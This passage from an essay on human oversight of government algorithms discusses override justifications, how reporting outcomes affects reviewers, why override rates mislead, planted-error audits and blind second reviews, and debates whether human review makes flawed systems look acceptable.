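Asking staff for reasons does not guarantee that they will give the real ones. Pretrial officers in Virginia must justify a formal override to the court in writing. But many of the pretrial workers Riley interviewed admitted to influencing the score informally, by choosing which facts went into it or how they passed on the result, sometimes without leaving any digital trace. The scoring rules leave room for this. Under the training, anyone who works 20 hours a week counts as employed, and one officer said he did not care whether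 the person paid tax on the wages. His reading may well be right, but another officer could score the same defendant differently, and the court would not see an override in either case.

Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so there is no good evidence for this step yet. At two minutes each, written reasons for 5,000 confirmations would also take about 167 hours, or 14 percent of the team's time, and reviewers in a hurry will start pasting in the same sentence. Asking for a reason on every override and on a random fifth of confirmations would take much less time. If those confirmations are chosen only after the reviewer has decided, she would still have to be ready to explain any decision.

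### Returning outcomes without making reviewers worse

Telling reviewers what happened afterwards does not necessarily improve their decisions. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome of each case did worse than people who saw only the score, and in the bail task they did no better than people who saw no score.

The likely reason is that a single outcome is always yes or no. A defendant with a 30 percent risk either comes to court or does not, and either result can make the estimate look wrong. After the first outcome, participants gave more extreme answers. Predictions of zero risk became 1.8 times as common in the bail task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. The share of bail predictions that matched the score fell from 43 percent for the first case to an average of 26 percent for the rest.

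An agency could instead report outcomes in groups, for example by telling a judge that 27 of the last 100 people she released with scores near 30 percent missed court. She could then see that the scores were about right, which she couldn't learn from a single case. Researchers have not yet tested whether grouping outcomes helps, but the experiment is a good reason not to send a message after every case.

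These figures would still leave out the people she detained, so the agency has to check those decisions another way, such as having a second person review a sample.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Agencies often report how many recommendations their staff override, but this number doesn't measure whether the overrides are correct. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations to stop a benefit, and 150 of the claimants in each set are entitled to it. If both teams override 100 recommendations, they report the same number, even if one team's overrides were all for entitled claimants and none of the other's were.

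| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations before review | 150 | 150 |
| Errors corrected | 70 | 15 |
| Errors introduced | 30 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 110 | 220 |

The number of wrong decisions after review is the number before review, minus the errors reviewers correct, plus the errors they introduce. If all errors do equal harm, a team reduces harm only when more than half of its overrides are right. Team B would have corrected about 15 errors by overriding 100 claims at random, so its reviewers appear unable to tell which recommendations are wrong.

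Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Wrongly stopping a family's rent money is worse than paying someone a month's benefit by mistake. If a wrongly stopped benefit does six times as much harm as a mistaken payment, Team B's 15 corrections prevent 90 units of harm and its 85 new errors cause 85. Team B then does slightly more good than harm, even though its reviewers are still guessing.

At that ratio, the recommendations are at fault. Stopping all 1,000 benefits would do 900 units of harm (150 × 6), while continuing them all would do 850. The agency should not be stopping benefits on this evidence, and even random overrides help because they keep some of those benefits going. A manager who looked only at the teams' results might wrongly conclude that Team B had good judgement.

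### Planted errors and blind second reviews

In practice, the manager has no count of the errors that reviewers correct and introduce, so she has to test for them. One way is to take closed files, where investigators have already established the right answer, change an entry in each so that the recommendation is wrong, and mix them into the normal queue. It works well to copy mistakes that have really happened, such as another woman's debt or a foster placement recorded as zero.

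The manager should also plant files where the recommendation is right but the claimant has a moving, irrelevant story. These would help her identify a reviewer who catches every planted error only by overriding every recommendation. If a team catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the manager can estimate its true detection rate at roughly 60 to 90 percent, which is precise enough to identify a team that approves everything without looking.

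Planted files cannot test what a reviewer learns from a phone call unless somebody plays the claimant. Staff who know about the tests may also be more careful for a while, though an agency may not mind that. The files must never lead to a real letter or payment.

A blind second review uses real cases. A second reviewer receives the same file without the score or the first reviewer's decision, and decides it afresh. If the two work independently and are equally likely to be wrong, with probability e, they will disagree in a share of cases equal to

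2e(1 − e).

If two reviewers disagree on 50 of 200 files, each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. The true rate could be higher, because two people who read the same false record may agree on the same mistake. Someone therefore has to investigate the disagreements and some of the agreements thoroughly. For the team of ten, 200 second reviews of 40 minutes would take about 133 hours, or 11 percent of one month's time, so an agency might do them twice a year.

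The same test can also measure how much the score influences decisions if the manager shows it to a random half of the second reviewers. If that half stops more benefits, seeing the score caused the difference, because the reviewers who saw it were chosen at random. Imai and colleagues used the same approach with the judge in Dane County.

### Does review make bad systems acceptable?

Green would probably see much of this as an attempt to fix a mistaken idea. He doubts that better training and design can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own, especially if the reasons are hidden.

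His deeper objection is that review makes flawed systems look safe. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. A government can satisfy most of these policies by adding a person. It can praise the algorithm as more objective than its staff, but answer complaints by saying that the staff make the decisions. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's precision while describing it as merely a "second opinion".

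The reviewer may also take the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators had done a poor job, but the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility because they chose to use the system.

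The standard reply is that review need not do everything. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer in a larger system for managing risk, and say it cannot address all risks. In their framework, someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for trends across many cases and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce the law. They judge all these layers together by whether they make harm less likely and less severe. This gives review a measure of success, which Green says current policies lack.

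The two positions are more similar than they sound. Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and leave decisions to machines, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues have not tested their framework on working reviewers, so it shows how the layers could fit together but not that agencies will maintain them.

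The main disagreement is about what happens to an agency's other safeguards once it has reviewers. If managers rely on reviewers to catch mistakes and stop looking for faults in the system, review can leave people worse off. The Dutch tax authority was slow to examine whom its model selected, and Rotterdam did not use its bias test. The reviewers did not make up for these neglected checks, although having reviewers may not be why the agencies neglected them.

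Even good reviewers can hide a fault if they correct for it one family at a time, as Allegheny's screeners did. If the screeners had recorded which fact led them to depart from the score each time, the county could have noticed that the score repeatedly failed to count the same kinds of entry in families' files, such as earlier foster placements.
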